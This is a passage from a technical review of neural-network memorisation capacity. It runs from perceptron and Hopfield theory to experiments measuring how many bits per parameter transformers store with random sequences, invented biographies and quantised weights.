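| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 bits |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 3.8 bits |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 5 bits |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 9,902 | 13.3 bits |

With 100 points, a writer could store any 13-bit message in the neuron by assigning each possible message a different one of the 9,902 labellings that the neuron can produce. But if coin tosses determine the labels, the chance that the neuron can reproduce all 100 is 9,902/2^100, or about 8 × 10^(−27). The neuron can always store three random labels, and it can store six with probability 1/2.

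### Two patterns per weight

The share of labellings that the neuron can produce, T(K, N)/2^K, equals the probability of getting at most N−1 heads in K−1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is 1 when K is at most N. If K = 2N, there are 2N−1 tosses, and by symmetry the probability is one half. The probability falls more steeply around K = 2N as N grows. A neuron with 1,000 weights can store random labels for 1,900 points about 99% of the time, but for 2,100 points only about 1.5% of the time. Cover therefore took two patterns per adjustable weight as the neuron's natural capacity.

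The weights in this calculation are real numbers with unlimited precision, but a single neuron can still store only two random labels per weight. Networks with many layers can store more labels per weight if the weights have enough digits, as in the constructions with about √N parameters. The transformers trained on random facts also reached about 2 bits per parameter, but this is probably a coincidence, because they had a different architecture and stored the names of objects instead of yes-or-no labels.

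The function count keeps rising as points are added, even after the neuron can no longer fit random labels. With 1,000 weights and a million points in general position, it is about 11,400 bits, because weight settings that agree on all the other points can differ on a new one. Over all 2^n combinations of n binary inputs, the count comes close to n² bits for large n, a result that Baldi and Vershynin credit to Zuev. For n = 100, it lies between 4,950 and 10,000 bits, although the neuron can store only about 200 random labels. The file-size bound still applies, so reaching 10,000 bits would take weights of about 100 bits each.

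The physicist David MacKay recast Cover's result as a problem in communication. A sender and a receiver both know the points, but only the sender knows the labels. The sender trains a neuron on the labelled points and transmits its weights, and the receiver runs the neuron to recover the labels. Like Cover, MacKay put the capacity at 2 bits per weight. *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks* (Friedland, Metere and Krell, 2018) counts only the labels that the neuron is certain to store, which gives 1 bit per parameter.

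That figure follows from Cover's formula, since T(N, N) = 2^N. Friedland and colleagues' separate proof is faulty because it assumes that only the signs of the weights affect the output. The weight pairs (2, −1) and (1, −2) have the same signs, but with inputs (1, 1) the first gives a total of 1 and the second a total of −1.

Their rules for whole networks are harder to defend. Capacities of neurons in the same layer add up, but a later layer can contribute no more bits than the previous layer has outputs. Under these rules, the network with layers of 1,000, 200, 500 and 1 holds 200,200 bits in its first hidden layer and only 700 in the rest. But 200 neurons output 200 bits for every pattern, so their total output grows with the number of patterns. With the first hidden layer frozen, the later layers would still have about 100,000 adjustable weights. According to Abu-Mostafa, the number of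 points that a network with one hidden layer can label freely is roughly proportional, under simple assumptions, to its number of inputs times its number of neurons. For the later layers, that product is also about 100,000.

### Gardner's measurement of the space of weights

In the late 1980s, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner found the same threshold of two patterns per weight by a different method. *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989) outlines it. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by the same positive number leaves its outputs unchanged, so the weights can be treated as a vector of fixed length, and each setting is a point on a sphere. Each random pattern rules out half the sphere. Gardner calculated the fraction f of the sphere that typically remains after K patterns.

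Any given weight setting fits each random pattern with probability 1/2, so the average of f over random patterns is 2^(−K), which never reaches zero and shows no threshold. A few unusually compatible sets of patterns inflate this average. To find the typical value, one has to average log f instead, which is much harder. Physicists do this with the replica method. They calculate the average of f^r for whole numbers r, which is the probability that r weight settings chosen at random all fit the same patterns. Then they extend the formula to values of r near zero, where (f^r − 1)/r approaches the natural logarithm of f.

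The formula contains the typical overlap between two surviving weight settings, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. The overlap rises as patterns accumulate and reaches 1 at K = 2N, when the surviving region has shrunk to a point. Extending a formula from whole numbers down to zero is not a valid step in a proof, but mathematicians later proved the threshold by using the convexity of the surviving region, as Gong and Li (2026) recount in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. Gardner's method also handles biased or correlated patterns, which Cover's count of random labels does not.

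### Weights of one bit each

Counting also works for weights of limited precision. If each of the N weights can only be +1 or −1, there are 2^N weight settings. Each setting fits K random patterns with probability 2^(−K), so the expected number of settings that fit is 2^(N−K). If K is well above N, almost certainly no setting fits all the patterns. This agrees with the file-size bound of N bits.

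An early calculation by Gardner and Bernard Derrida gave a threshold of 4/π, or about 1.27 patterns per weight. That is impossible, because one bit cannot hold 1.27 random labels, and Gardner and Derrida also showed that one of the calculation's assumptions failed. Krauth and Mézard corrected the calculation and predicted about 0.83. They also gave a rough geometric argument, in which the 2^N weight settings are the corners of a cube inscribed in Gardner's sphere. The fraction of the sphere that fits all the patterns falls to 2^(−N) at about 0.85 patterns per weight, and beyond that it would be expected to contain less than one corner. Their full calculation finds where the logarithm of the number of fitting corners reaches zero, which is at 0.83.

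The gap between 0.83 and 1 arises because the weight settings are spread unevenly over the labellings. With 1,000 one-bit weights and 900 patterns, there are on average 2^100 weight settings for each possible labelling. But the neuron's fixed rule for turning weights into labels maps the settings to a small minority of labellings and leaves nearly all the others with no setting that produces them.

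Proving the prediction took more than thirty years. Earlier proofs showed only that the threshold was above zero and below a value slightly less than 1. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) proved that the neuron can store patterns up to the predicted value, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proved that it cannot store more. Each proof assumed a numerical condition on a complicated function. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) proved both conditions using computer arithmetic with guaranteed bounds on every rounding error. The threshold lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 patterns per weight.

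Some networks with one-bit weights can store more per weight than a single neuron can. *Information theory of a multilayer neural network with discrete weights* examines a network with one hidden layer whose output depends on whether the number of hidden units in one of their two states is odd or even. The paper uses methods from statistical physics to show that such a network can reach the full capacity of one stored bit per bit of weight. The single neuron's lower capacity is therefore not a general limit of one-bit weights.

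Even below the threshold, suitable weights may be hard to find. Gong and Li proved that nearly all the one-bit settings that fit the patterns are isolated from one another. To get from one of them to any other, one has to flip at least a fixed fraction of the weights, and flipping fewer always spoils some pattern. A procedure that improves the weights a few at a time cannot move between these solutions without making errors on the way. (Rare regions with many solutions close together may also exist.)

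### How the writing rule limits a memory

A Hopfield network lets us compare the best possible weights with weights set by a simple procedure. One format for storing data in the network reaches order N³ bits but is impractical. The network can also store vectors of N values, each +1 or −1, as stable states, which it leaves unchanged. If it starts from a damaged copy of a stored vector, it can settle into the original. Abu-Mostafa and St. Jacques proved that no choice of weights can make more than N arbitrary vectors stable. Each vector holds N bits, so the network can store at most N² bits this way.

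This limit is consistent with Gardner's higher figure of two patterns per weight, or about 2N patterns for a neuron with about N incoming weights. The limit applies to arbitrary vectors, including awkward ones, while Gardner's figure is for random vectors. Cover's formula has the same gap between the N labels that a neuron can certainly store and the 2N that it can store half the time. Gardner also dropped the requirement that the weights be symmetric.

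The usual way to store vectors in a Hopfield network is the outer-product rule, also known as Hebb's rule. It sets the weight between two neurons by multiplying their values in each vector and adding up the products over all the vectors. The weight is positive if the two values usually match and negative if they usually differ.

McEliece, Posner and colleagues (1987), in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*, calculated how many random vectors this rule can store. In a rough version of the calculation, when the network is in one of m stored vectors, that vector contributes about N in the correct direction to the signal reaching each of the N neurons. The other vectors add random noise with a standard deviation of about √(mN). A neuron makes an error if the noise outweighs the correct part, which has a probability of roughly e^(−N/2m). For all N neurons to be right, this probability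 must be below about 1/N, so m can be at most N/(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. For every stored vector to be exactly right, the network must avoid errors in nearly N² places, which halves the limit to N/(4 ln N).

With 1,000 neurons, these formulas give about 72 vectors if most must be stable and 36 if all must be. The formulas are exact only in the limit of large N, but they fall far short of 1,000 vectors. The network can hold more if its user accepts a few wrong values in each vector. Krauth and Mézard give figures for the number of random vectors per neuron, including a version of the outer-product rule that keeps only the sign of each weight:

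| Weights | Outer-product rule | Best possible weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 0.14 | 2 |
| One bit | about 0.1 | 0.83 |

Cutting each weight to a single bit reduces the outer-product rule's capacity by less than a third. The best one-bit weights can store about six times as many vectors as the rule can at full precision, so choosing the weights better increases capacity far more here than storing them more precisely.

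## Measuring capacity with random sequences

For a single neuron, theory gives both the best possible capacity and the capacity of a simple rule for setting the weights. Nobody has such formulas for a transformer trained in the ordinary way. Researchers therefore estimate its capacity by experiment: they train it on data that it can only memorise, and measure how much it retains. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo studied the capacity of recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, in *Capacity and trainability in recurrent neural networks* (2017). The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter for transformers comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*

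Morris and colleagues begin with N sequences of 64 tokens. They draw each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then train a new network on these sequences and use its probabilities to compute the codelength of each one. The saving on a sequence is 704 bits minus its codelength. For example, if the network gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, the codelength is 64 bits and the saving is 640 bits.

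The savings on all N sequences add up to the memorised bits for that dataset. Morris and colleagues then repeat the experiment with larger values of N. While the dataset is small, the network memorises nearly all of it, and the total grows by almost 704 bits with each added sequence. Beyond a certain dataset size, the total levels off. The highest total across dataset sizes is the network's measured capacity.

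### Why only storage can produce a saving

A short codelength for English text may mean only that the network learned English. Random tokens rule this out because each sequence is independent of the others. Even a network that had stored all but one of them perfectly would have no information about the last. The reference is the best code for an unseen sequence, which takes exactly 704 bits on average.

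A network could still do well on an unseen sequence by luck, but this is as rare as a random string having a short program. The chance of saving k bits or more is at most 2^(−k).

The same count works for a whole dataset. Suppose the weights have 2^C possible states. Any one state saves C + k bits or more on at most a fraction 2^(−(C+k)) of the possible datasets. Even if training always found the best state for the dataset it was given, the chance of such a saving would be at most

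2^C × 2^(−(C+k)) = 2^(−k).

A network with room for 20 million bits thus has almost no chance of saving 20,000,100 bits on random data. A large measured saving is therefore strong evidence that the weights have at least that many bits' worth of states. The experiment gives a lower bound on the number of states, while the file size gives an upper bound.

Even if a network memorised all 16,000 different sequences perfectly, the average codelength would still be log₂ 16,000, or about 14 bits, because the network can at best give each sequence a probability of 1/16,000. This is Hartley's measure for a choice among 16,000 possibilities. The first tokens of a sequence have to identify it before the network can complete the rest. Memorisation can therefore save at most about 690 of the 704 bits per sequence on average.

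### Capacity across depth and width

Morris and colleagues trained networks with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, using the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each training run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. They trained each network five times on each dataset size, with different random starting weights and different data each time. They used the 16-bit format BF16 except when testing precision.

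They reported sixteen combinations of depth and width in detail. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. In the table, each cell gives the measured capacity in bits per parameter, first for BF16 and then for the 32-bit format float32:

| Layers | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
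| 1 | 3.93 / 4.23 | 3.74 / 3.92 | 3.61 / 3.65 | 2.88 / 3.12 |
| 2 | 3.56 / 4.16 | 3.94 / 4.08 | 3.89 / 3.99 | 3.66 / 4.01 |
| 4 | 3.37 / 3.92 | 3.39 / 3.98 | 3.53 / 3.78 | 3.51 / 3.68 |
| 8 | 2.86 / 3.02 | 3.19 / 3.83 | 3.49 / 3.89 | 3.65 / 3.96 |

The smallest of these networks has 80,400 parameters and holds 316,000 bits in BF16. The largest has 6.86 million parameters and holds 25.1 million bits. The parameter count rises 85-fold and the capacity 79-fold, so capacity is nearly proportional to size over this range.

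The means are 3.51 bits per parameter in BF16 and 3.83 in float32. Morris and colleagues give both an uncertainty of ±0.1, which is about right for the mean of sixteen networks but much smaller than the differences between networks. The BF16 figures range from 2.86 to 3.94, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The two lowest are for the widest one-layer network and the narrowest eight-layer network. Going from one layer to eight lowers the capacity per parameter by more than a quarter at width 32 and raises it by about the same proportion at width 256. Measured capacity therefore depends on a network's shape, but the experiment does not show whether badly proportioned networks can store less or are just harder to train.

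Morris and colleagues give a range of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for BF16, and their headline figure of 3.6 is near the top of it. Dividing the combined capacity of the sixteen BF16 networks by their combined parameter count gives 3.54. *How much can language models memorize?*, the version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, still puts the capacity at approximately 3.6.

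These figures are based on all parameters, including the token embeddings. The embeddings of the 2,048 tokens make up 82% of the parameters in the smallest network and 8% in the largest, yet the two networks have similar capacities, 3.93 and 3.65 bits per parameter. Leaving the embeddings out of the parameter count would give the smallest network more than 20 bits per parameter, which is more than its 16-bit weights could hold.

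A figure caption in the 2025 version gives a capacity of 23.9 MB, but the unit must be megabits. The largest network's capacity is 25.1 million bits, which is 23.9 binary megabits, or about 3.1 megabytes. It could not store 23.9 megabytes, because its whole BF16 weight file takes up only 13.7 megabytes.

### What sixteen more bits per weight bought

Switching from BF16 to float32 doubles the size of the weight file and gives each weight 65,536 times as many possible bit patterns. All sixteen additional bits go to the mantissa, which grows from 7 bits to 23, so the range of possible magnitudes stays practically the same and the values within it become much more closely spaced.

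By Hartley's rule, switching from BF16 to float32 makes room for 16 more bits per weight. Measured capacity rose by only 0.31 bits per parameter on average, about 2% of the added room. All sixteen networks gained capacity, by between 0.04 and 0.64 bits per parameter. The average gain is equivalent to multiplying the number of usable values per weight by 2^0.31, or about 1.24, instead of 65,536. As a share of the file-size bound, measured capacity fell from 22% in BF16 to 12% in float32.

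The comparison shows that a trained network's storage is not a fixed fraction of its file size. These trained networks evidently made little use of the extra digits of precision, unlike the hand-built networks that memorise N points with about √N parameters.

Morris and colleagues compared only 16 bits with 32, so their experiment doesn't show how far the weights could be shortened before the network lost what it had memorised. In particular, it doesn't show that 3.5 bits per weight are enough to write the trained network down. They also changed the precision used in training, which affects both how finely the computer stores the weights and how accurately it can make small adjustments to them. Part of the 0.31-bit increase may therefore come from better training.

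### Whether longer training would store more

Morris and colleagues define the capacity of a learning algorithm as the most that its trained networks memorise about any dataset. They acknowledge that their result is only a lower bound on the capacity of the architecture itself, because training is not guaranteed to find the best weights. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the plateau as a clear upper bound on capacity, but it shows only where their training procedure stopped increasing memorisation. Another procedure might find weights that hold more. The usual rule for setting a Hopfield network's weights, for example, stores a small fraction of what the best weights can.

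One reason for caution is that every training run had the same length. A million steps of 2,048 sequences make about 2.05 billion presentations, which the N sequences share. The number of exposures per sequence is therefore:

| Sequences in the dataset | Exposures per sequence |
| --- | --- |
| 16,000 | 128,000 |
| 4,000,000 | 512 |
| 8,000,000 | 256 |

In the training curves that Morris and colleagues describe for one network, most datasets of 16,000 or more sequences ended with between 3.56 and 3.65 million memorised bits. The two largest ended lower, with 2.95 million bits for 4 million sequences and 1.98 million bits for 8 million. Morris and colleagues expected both totals to keep rising towards the plateau with more training, so the lower totals probably reflect too few exposures to each sequence rather than a loss of capacity.

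(They say that this network has 8 million parameters, which does not fit their table of capacities. There, a network of 6.86 million parameters holds about seven times as much. It could also store a dataset of 16,000 sequences completely, which would give a total of about 11 million bits. The totals in the text would suit a network of about one million parameters. The figures from the table are the ones to use for capacity, and the training curves are still useful for how the total changes with N.)

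The maximum depends much less on the largest datasets. About 36,000 sequences contain as many bits as the largest network in the table can hold. Each sequence in a dataset of that size would appear about 57,000 times during training.

Even so, the last part of a memory may take a disproportionate amount of training to fill. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, timed how long small transformers took to learn random labels with 99% accuracy. The time grew exponentially with the fraction f of the measured capacity that the labels would fill, and was roughly

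12.07 × e^(11.11f) passes through the data.

This comes to about 190 passes when the labels fill a quarter of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. The fit covers fractions up to 0.51, and the training settings differed from those of Morris and colleagues, so we cannot use it to calculate how much more their networks could have stored. But the fit makes it plausible that a curve that looks flat is still rising slowly.

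*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) provides some direct evidence of this. A 2.2-million-parameter network reached 3.95 bits per parameter on the same kind of random sequences, and its total was still rising slowly when training ended.

Basareh and colleagues make a broader criticism, attributing the linear relation between size and storage in earlier work, including Morris and colleagues', to limited training and a limited search for good training settings. In their experiments on random facts, they tried 60 settings for each of two learning-rate schedules and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. (The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the weights.) The criticism about limited training is weak, because sequences in Morris and colleagues' datasets near the capacity limit had more than 40,000 exposures each. The criticism about settings could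 well be right. But Basareh and colleagues' networks reached only about 2 bits per parameter with the embeddings counted, so their more thorough search does not show that a transformer can store more than 3.6. The two experiments also used different standards, since Basareh and colleagues required a network to get every fact right, while a codelength also counts partial knowledge.

### Two small sources of overestimation

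The method of adding up the savings can raise the total. Morris and colleagues' definition lets the encoder use either the trained network or the reference model, whichever gives the sequence the higher probability. So a sequence that the network predicts worse than chance counts as zero instead of reducing the total.

A real decoder would need one extra bit per sequence to identify which of the two codes the encoder had used, so leaving out the negative savings inflates the total by at most N bits for N sequences. With 16,000 sequences, the limit is 16,000 bits out of about 3.6 million, or less than half a percent. With 4 million sequences, it is 4 million bits, which is more than the 2.95 million bits that the network appeared to memorise. The average saving is then less than one bit per sequence, and the total alone is poor evidence that the network stored anything. The capacity estimate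 still holds because the total was at least as high with 16,000 sequences.

Choosing the highest of several totals also biases the estimate upward. The totals on the plateau of the training curves lie within about 3% of each other, so picking the highest instead of a typical one raises the estimate by a percent or two. Both effects are smaller than the differences between networks of different shapes.

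### Random bits with unequal exposure

Other experiments with random data have given lower figures, which shows how much the result depends on the training and counting methods. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits. Capacity again grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but was only about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer networks and 1 bit for twelve-layer networks.

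The probability of showing a sequence was inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in a language, so the second sequence appeared half as often as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as often. The twelve-layer networks were trained on 51 million presentations in all, of which the first sequence accounted for about 4.2 million, the ten-thousandth about 420 and the last about 42. The hundred most common sequences contain only 10,000 bits in total but made up 43% of the presentations.

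Nguyen and colleagues also counted differently. They treated a sequence as memorised once the network predicted 90% of its digits correctly, and then counted all 100 of its bits. Since the networks memorised the sequences roughly in order of rank, they used the highest memorised rank as the number of memorised sequences. A twelve-layer network with a million parameters reached a rank of about 10,000, which gives about a million bits, or 1 bit per parameter.

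This way of counting can give a total that is too high or too low. A network that is right about each digit with probability 0.9, and assigns it that probability, saves only 0.53 bits per digit, or 53 bits per sequence, so crediting 100 bits can overstate what it has stored. A sequence with 85% of its digits right is credited with zero bits, although the network has clearly stored some information about it. The loss was still falling gradually at the end of training, so the figures of 0.5 and 1 are estimates of how much these networks had stored under this schedule. They are compatible with a higher capacity under equal and much longer exposure.

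The same experiments showed that networks memorise random sequences in fewer exposures after memorising others. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the whole dataset with new random sequences partway through training. Accuracy immediately dropped to chance, as expected, but then rose much faster than it had the first time. The largest one-layer networks memorised some of the new sequences after a single exposure. Nguyen and colleagues call this effect meta-memorisation.

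So a network does learn something reusable from random data, even though nothing it learns helps it predict a sequence it has not seen. To find out where the network stores this reusable learning and where it stores particular sequences, Nguyen and colleagues took a one-layer network that had learned the second dataset and forgotten the first. They restored the feed-forward weights from before the switch and kept the newer attention weights. The hybrid network predicted the first dataset better than chance without retraining. This suggests that the feed-forward layers hold much of the information about particular sequences, while the attention layers learn a general way to identify which sequence they are given. Weights used for identification are necessary for retrieving the memorised data but need not store much of it, which may be one reason the average per parameter is far below the file-size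 bound.

### Random labels and a figure of 0.8

Song and Ye adapted Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and found a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. Each of their examples had four random tokens followed by a random label, all from a vocabulary of 115. Only the label counted towards the total. It carries log₂ 115, or about 6.8, bits, compared with 704 bits for one of Morris and colleagues' sequences.

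The four input tokens carry about 27 bits, which don't count towards the network's measured capacity. But the network has to use them to tell the examples apart, and each example it identifies can add one short label to the total. In a 64-token sequence, the first few tokens identify the sequence, and dozens of later tokens can then count towards the total. It seems reasonable that a network that uses more of its weights to tell inputs apart would score lower per parameter.

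Short random labels cannot be the whole explanation for a figure near 0.8. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a similar task, although its inputs were more regular than Song and Ye's, being pairs of numbers instead of four random tokens. Two-layer transformers learned a random value from 1 to 512 for each pair of numbers in the same range. Each value carries 9 bits, so the labels are almost as short as Song and Ye's, but the trained networks memorised 80% of the examples and stored 2.9 bits per parameter. With only the embeddings trained and the other weights left at random values, they stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter.

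Song and Ye's training settings are the more likely cause of most of the gap. They chose them to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later finds the general rule behind them, and such settings are poorly suited to filling a memory:

- **Weight decay.** Every training step shrank all the weights by 0.1%. A weight that received no other adjustments would lose half its size in about 700 steps, so the network had to keep relearning what it had stored.
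- **Dropout.** During training, the program set a random 20% of certain internal values to zero. A network can cope with this by storing information redundantly, which uses up room.
- **Early stopping.** Training ended after 100 passes without a sufficient improvement in the loss, and after 5,000 passes at most. Slow gains near the capacity limit could have gone unrealised.

The networks were also tiny, with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters and widths of 10 to 22. All were smaller than the smallest network in Morris and colleagues' table.

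Finally, Song and Ye included negative savings in the total, so confident mistakes can lower it. If the network gives a correct label a probability of one in a million, the label's codelength is 19.9 bits and the saving is −13.1 bits, which cancels out nearly two perfectly memorised labels. On a dataset too large for the network, many such mistakes could make the total understate how much the network has stored. Morris and colleagues' rule would have counted each of them as zero.

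The result is consistent within Song and Ye's setting. They tested six widths, eight dataset sizes and two random seeds, and a straight line fits the six capacities almost perfectly. The 0.785 figure is the slope of that line, which starts at 625 bits for a network with no parameters. Forcing the line through zero raises the slope to 0.83. Song and Ye used the slope to compare datasets with networks of different sizes, which requires only a consistent scale. They did not vary weight decay, dropout and the scoring rule separately, so nobody yet knows how much of the difference from 3.6 each explains.

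## Measuring capacity with facts

People usually want a language model to recall facts, however they are worded, rather than random strings. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity with invented biographies, which state random facts in ordinary English. They found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, less than the figure of about 3.6 for random sequences.

Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and uses "he" or "she". A program picks each value at random from a fixed list, except the place of work, which follows from the employer. There are 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, so the number of combinations is

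67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2 ≈ 2.1 × 10^14,

and each person's facts carry log₂ of that, or 47.6 bits. The program also picks each name from 160 million possible ones. It has 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffles the six sentences, so a network can meet the same facts 1,000 times and almost never see the same text twice.

### From losses to bits

The average codelength of the whole text would say little about the facts, because most of the words belong to the templates. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore add up only the codelengths of the tokens that spell out names and values. Suppose there are N people, N₀ possible names and S₀ possible combinations of facts, and the network needs on average L₁ bits for a name and L₂ bits for all of that person's facts. The bits per parameter for a network with P parameters are

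R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − L₁) + (log₂ S₀ − L₂)] / P.

Both terms in the brackets count the bits saved relative to a reader who knows the lists but none of the people. L₁ can't fall to zero, because the network can't predict whose biography comes next. With a million people, the best it can do is give each name a probability of one in a million, so a name takes 19.9 bits instead of 27.3, a saving of about 7.3. If the network also needs 10 bits for each person's facts, it saves another 37.6 bits. The total is about 45 million bits for the million people, or 1.8 bits per parameter for a network with 25 million parameters.

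Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weights must be able to hold at least this many bits, apart from small terms and on average over random datasets. The proof starts with a single random item that has M possible values. If the weights have W possible settings, the average probability p of the right answer is at most W/M, so log₂ W ≥ log₂(pM). A longer argument extends this to many items by predicting each from the earlier ones and summing their contributions. The average of the log₂ probabilities is never more than log₂ of the average probability, so the bound still holds with codelengths in place of probabilities.

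### Two bits after a thousand exposures

They trained networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters, using a slightly modernised GPT-2 design, on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter at every dataset size, and none stored more than 2.3. A network learned nearly everything if the dataset contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter.

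These figures leave out the embeddings of unused tokens. The biographies use only 3,275 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so excluding the rest reduces the smallest standard GPT-2 from 124 million parameters to 88 million. Including them would lower that network's figure from 2 bits per parameter to about 1.4. Leaving them out seems fair, since training probably stores little in them.

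With only 100 exposures, the best networks reached about 1 bit per parameter. The weights have the same number of possible states in both cases, so the difference reflects how fast training stores facts in them. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern with real company records. The number of facts a network could learn with at least 95% accuracy was almost zero below about 35 passes through the data and levelled off at around 1,000 passes.

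R measures how well a network predicts biographies, which doesn't guarantee that it can answer questions about the people in them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this ability by training each network further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asking it about the other half. The networks could answer nearly as much as they had memorised, except at the capacity limit, where accuracy fell by a factor of about 1.2.

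Networks needed varied wording to be able to answer questions about the facts. When each person had a single fixed biography, networks still stored almost 2 bits per parameter, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that such networks could answer almost no questions. A fixed biography also contains about 43 bits of arbitrary wording (log₂(50^6 × 720)), which R does not count. A network that stored all the wording as well as the facts would hold about 1.8 times as much as R indicates.

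### Architecture and junk data

The design of the network made little difference after 1,000 exposures. GPT-2 reached about 2 bits per parameter even without any feed-forward layers, so attention layers and embeddings can evidently hold facts too. At 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. The LLaMA and Mistral designs also matched GPT-2 at 1,000 exposures, but at 100 their capacity was lower by a factor of about 1.3. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this difference to a type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train.

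Mixture-of-experts networks have many alternative feed-forward blocks (the experts) and use only a few of them for each token. In one test, a network with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters on any one token, but its capacity per parameter, counting all the experts, was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary network's.

Low-quality data reduced capacity far more. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, too many for any one of them to appear often. With 100 exposures to each of the useful biographies, capacity for them fell 20-fold. The drop was only 2-fold when a special token marked the start of every useful biography, and capacity didn't fall when the junk kept repeating the same 1,000 people. The token helped this much without removing any junk, so the junk probably slowed learning rather than using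 up capacity.

### Storing facts in shorter weights

Quantisation rounds the weights to a format with fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained 16-bit networks to 8-bit integers and found practically no loss, so the networks still stored about 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of the file-size bound. Rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits per parameter. The file-size bound doesn't explain this drop, since 4-bit weights can hold twice what the networks had stored. They suggested that good 4-bit models might need rounding during training, so that the network can adapt to it.

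Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tried this with similar biographies and 1,000 exposures. The table shows how much their networks stored as a share of what 16-bit networks of the same size stored:

| Weights during training | 2.5 million parameters | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4-bit | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
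| 3-bit | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Three values | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |

The smallest 4-bit network kept 89%, while rounding after training had left Allen-Zhu and Li's networks with about a third. A storage limit would not explain why the larger three-valued networks in the bottom row stored less per parameter, because every network had the same number of bits to learn per parameter. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tracked capacity during training and found that the larger three-valued networks learned many facts and then lost most of them. The loss began after the learning rate had fallen into a harmful range. Keeping the rate high until the last tenth of training raised the largest network's capacity 4.3-fold. Still, none of the training changes they tried at 25 million parameters raised capacity above 0.4 bits per parameter, about a quarter of the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits that a three-valued weight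 can hold.

Low-precision arithmetic during training also slows the learning of facts, even if the weights stay precise. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) stored the weights at 32 bits but rounded the numbers in most of the multiplications to 4 bits. On biographies alone, their networks needed 1.32 times as many exposures as networks with 16-bit arithmetic to recall the same share of facts. When they mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, the factor was 1.52. The average loss rose by only 0.5% and 2% in the two cases.

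For models trained on ordinary text, *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) reports milder effects. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits usually lowered factual recall, especially in smaller models, but never severely, and sometimes improved it. Perhaps these models had unused capacity, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li had filled theirs.

### Why 2 and not 3.6?

The experiments with biographies and with random sequences differed in data, training length and scoring, so any explanation of the gap is an inference. The number format is an unlikely cause, because both experiments used 16-bit formats and Allen-Zhu and Li got nearly identical results when they switched to BF16.

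The small amount of information in each biography does not seem to explain the lower capacity measured with facts. The network has to recognise one name among a million to be counted as storing about 55 bits, while recognising a random sequence is similarly hard and counts for up to 690 bits. If this difference explained the lower capacity, capacity should rise when each person has more facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested up to 50 attributes per person and values made of up to 50 random pieces, and the best networks still stored about 2 bits per parameter.

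Networks trained on one fixed biography per person stored slightly fewer bits of fact than networks trained on several wordings. This comparison gives no evidence that having to recall facts under many wordings reduces how much a network can store, although the networks trained on fixed biographies may have used some of their capacity to store the wording.

The remaining possible explanation for the gap is the length of training. Near the capacity limit, Morris and colleagues trained on each random sequence more than 40,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. Raising the number of exposures per biography from 100 to 1,000 had already doubled the measured capacity. However, when Lu and colleagues gave one network 10% more facts than its estimated limit, it failed to learn them all even in 3,000 passes. Longer training still seems the most likely source of at least part of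 the gap, because a test that requires nearly every fact to be right can miss gains in partial knowledge.

### Width that grows with the logarithm

Basareh and colleagues got only about 2 bits per parameter on random facts despite up to 40,000 exposures. The result they emphasise is the logarithmic growth in width. By their fit, the narrowest one-layer network able to memorise N facts has a width of about

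d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

Doubling a large dataset adds only about 2 to the width. Basareh and colleagues describe this scaling as much better than the linear relation in earlier studies.

The 49,920 facts in the largest dataset carry 14.02 bits each, or about 700,000 bits in all. The 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table would need to hold about 152 bits each to store all the facts alone. Even as 32-bit numbers, they could hold at most about 148,000 bits in total, so the embedding table must hold at least 552,000.

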